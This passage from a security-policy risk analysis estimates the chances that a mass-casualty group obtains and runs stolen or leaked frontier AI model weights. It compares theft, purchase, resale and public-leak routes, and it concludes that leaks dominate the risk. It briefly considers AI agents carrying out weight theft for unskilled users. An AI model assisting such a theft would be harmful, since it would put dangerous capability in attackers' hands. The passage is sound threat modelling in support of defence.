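**A mass-casualty actor seeks it.** This is the most speculative link for the first two routes. Al-Qaeda's offer for uranium shows that such a group may pay more than $1 million for one rare item. But there is no well-documented case of a terrorist group paying strangers for a very difficult break-in, although criminals have sold hacking services for about 25 years. If the chance had been 12% in each of those years, the probability of seeing no case would be only about 4% (0.88²⁵). The high case of 5% is therefore plausible, but a figure much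 above 12% is hard to defend unless such attempts usually stay secret. The UN team also reports that terrorist groups use AI mainly for propaganda, which suggests that few are seeking a frontier model's weights. A free copy would attract many more people, including those who could never have paid for one.

**The actor obtains a genuine copy.** The ranges for the two paid routes allow for hackers who cheat their client and for sellers who are frauds or undercover officers. The 10–40% range for a purchase may be too high, given the fake uranium sold to al-Qaeda and the sting operations in Georgia. A famous leak is much easier to verify because thousands of people test the same file.

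**The actor can run it.** Any group that could pay for a theft could also afford to rent the computing power, so the range mostly reflects doubts about the group's skill and the risk that it would be noticed. The estimate is higher for a public leak, because other people would do most of the technical work, and for a group that steals the weights itself, because it must already have capable people.

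### The link that matters most on each route

A commissioned theft is improbable mainly because so few terrorist groups have the money, the contacts and the wish to attempt one. The chance of a serious attempt is therefore the smallest probability in the estimate, though better security still helps. If several groups started trying every year, the estimate would rise in proportion.

For a group that buys access, the theft is the step most likely to fail. AI could also change this estimate faster than the others. If AI agents became able to carry out such a theft for an unskilled user, the 0.1–3% chance might approach the 5–30% for a hired crew.

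The chance of buying from an earlier thief depends most on whether a copy reaches anyone who sells to strangers. This route is the least likely in the low case because all five links are doubtful. In the high case it is about as likely as a commissioned theft, since a few careless sales by earlier buyers would be enough.

The chance of terrorists getting a model through a public leak depends almost entirely on whether a leak happens. Multiplying the probabilities of the first two links puts the chance of a leak between 0.15% and 9% a year. No closed frontier model has leaked publicly since late 2022, but this is only weak evidence that the figure is below 9%, because even at 9% a year there would be a 69% chance of seeing no leak in four years (0.91⁴).

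The leak accounts for about 95% of the total risk across all routes in the low case and 85% in the high case. Police stings and controls on terrorist money work only on routes where a terrorist has to find and pay someone, so they can reduce just a small part of the risk if these inputs are roughly right.

### After a leak

Once a closed frontier model is public, the first two links are complete and only the last three remain. In the low case, 50% × 90% × 50% gives about a 23% chance that a mass-casualty actor soon has a working copy. In the high case, 90% × 100% × 90% gives 81%. Even the low figure is more than twice the high-case total of about 8.5% for all four routes before a leak.

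Money would also matter much less after a leak. Before one, only organisations with perhaps a million dollars to spare could commission a theft. Afterwards, users would only have to pay to run the model, and that cost would fall as hobbyists made smaller versions. Lone attackers could then use the model too, and they are far more numerous than rich terrorist groups and harder to watch.

These figures count a copy even if free open-weight models have overtaken it. If half of the copies arrive too late to be better than a free model, the chance of gaining a useful advantage is half as large. The reduction should be larger for a purchase, which may come long after the theft, than for a leak by a hacker who wants attention and publishes the file at once.

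### Why the links aren't independent

Multiplying average probabilities gives the wrong answer when one factor, such as a group's competence, affects several links. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one in ten groups seeking a model is competent. A competent group has an 80% chance of obtaining a genuine copy and a 90% chance of being able to run it. For the others, the chances are 5% and 20%.

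Across all the groups, the average chance of obtaining a copy is 12.5%, and the average chance of being able to run one is 27%. The average chance of doing both is 8.1%. Multiplying the two averages gives only 3.4%, which understates the danger by more than half, because the groups that get a copy are mostly the ones that can run it. Nearly all of the danger comes from the competent tenth of groups.

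Improvements in AI could also raise the probability of several links at once. A better model is more attractive to steal, may help with the theft, and can help an inexperienced user run it. If the probabilities of three links double, the overall estimate is eight times as high. The high case, in which every link is at the top of its range, is therefore less unlikely than it would be if the links varied independently.

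Other connections work in the opposite direction. A company that discovers a theft can warn governments, which can then pose as sellers and alert the firms that rent out computers. That would make a purchase harder just when a genuine copy was available. It would do little against a leak, because people can download the file without dealing with anyone.

The routes also overlap. One theft can lead to a private sale and then to a leak by a buyer, so adding the last two columns counts some thefts twice. This hardly affects the total, because the estimate for a leak is much larger than the others. The overlap does mean that preventing one theft by a state or a criminal could close two routes to terrorists. A leak also removes any reason to commission a theft of the same model.

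### Possession is not an attack

Every chain in the table ends with a mass-casualty actor who has a genuine copy of the model and can run it. The probability of an attack is lower than the probability of possession, perhaps much lower, because the actor would still need materials, a place to work, practical skill and enough time without being caught. The model can't directly supply any of these.

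The UN team describes two British cases in which a man was interested in a weapon but did not use it. One man with links to Islamic State had instructions for making mustard gas when he was convicted of planning an attack. The other had tried to develop ricin, a poison, but was convicted in 2025 of murdering people by stabbing them. A better model might have helped either man with the parts he found difficult, but because a person who wants to kill soon can use a knife, it might also have made no difference.
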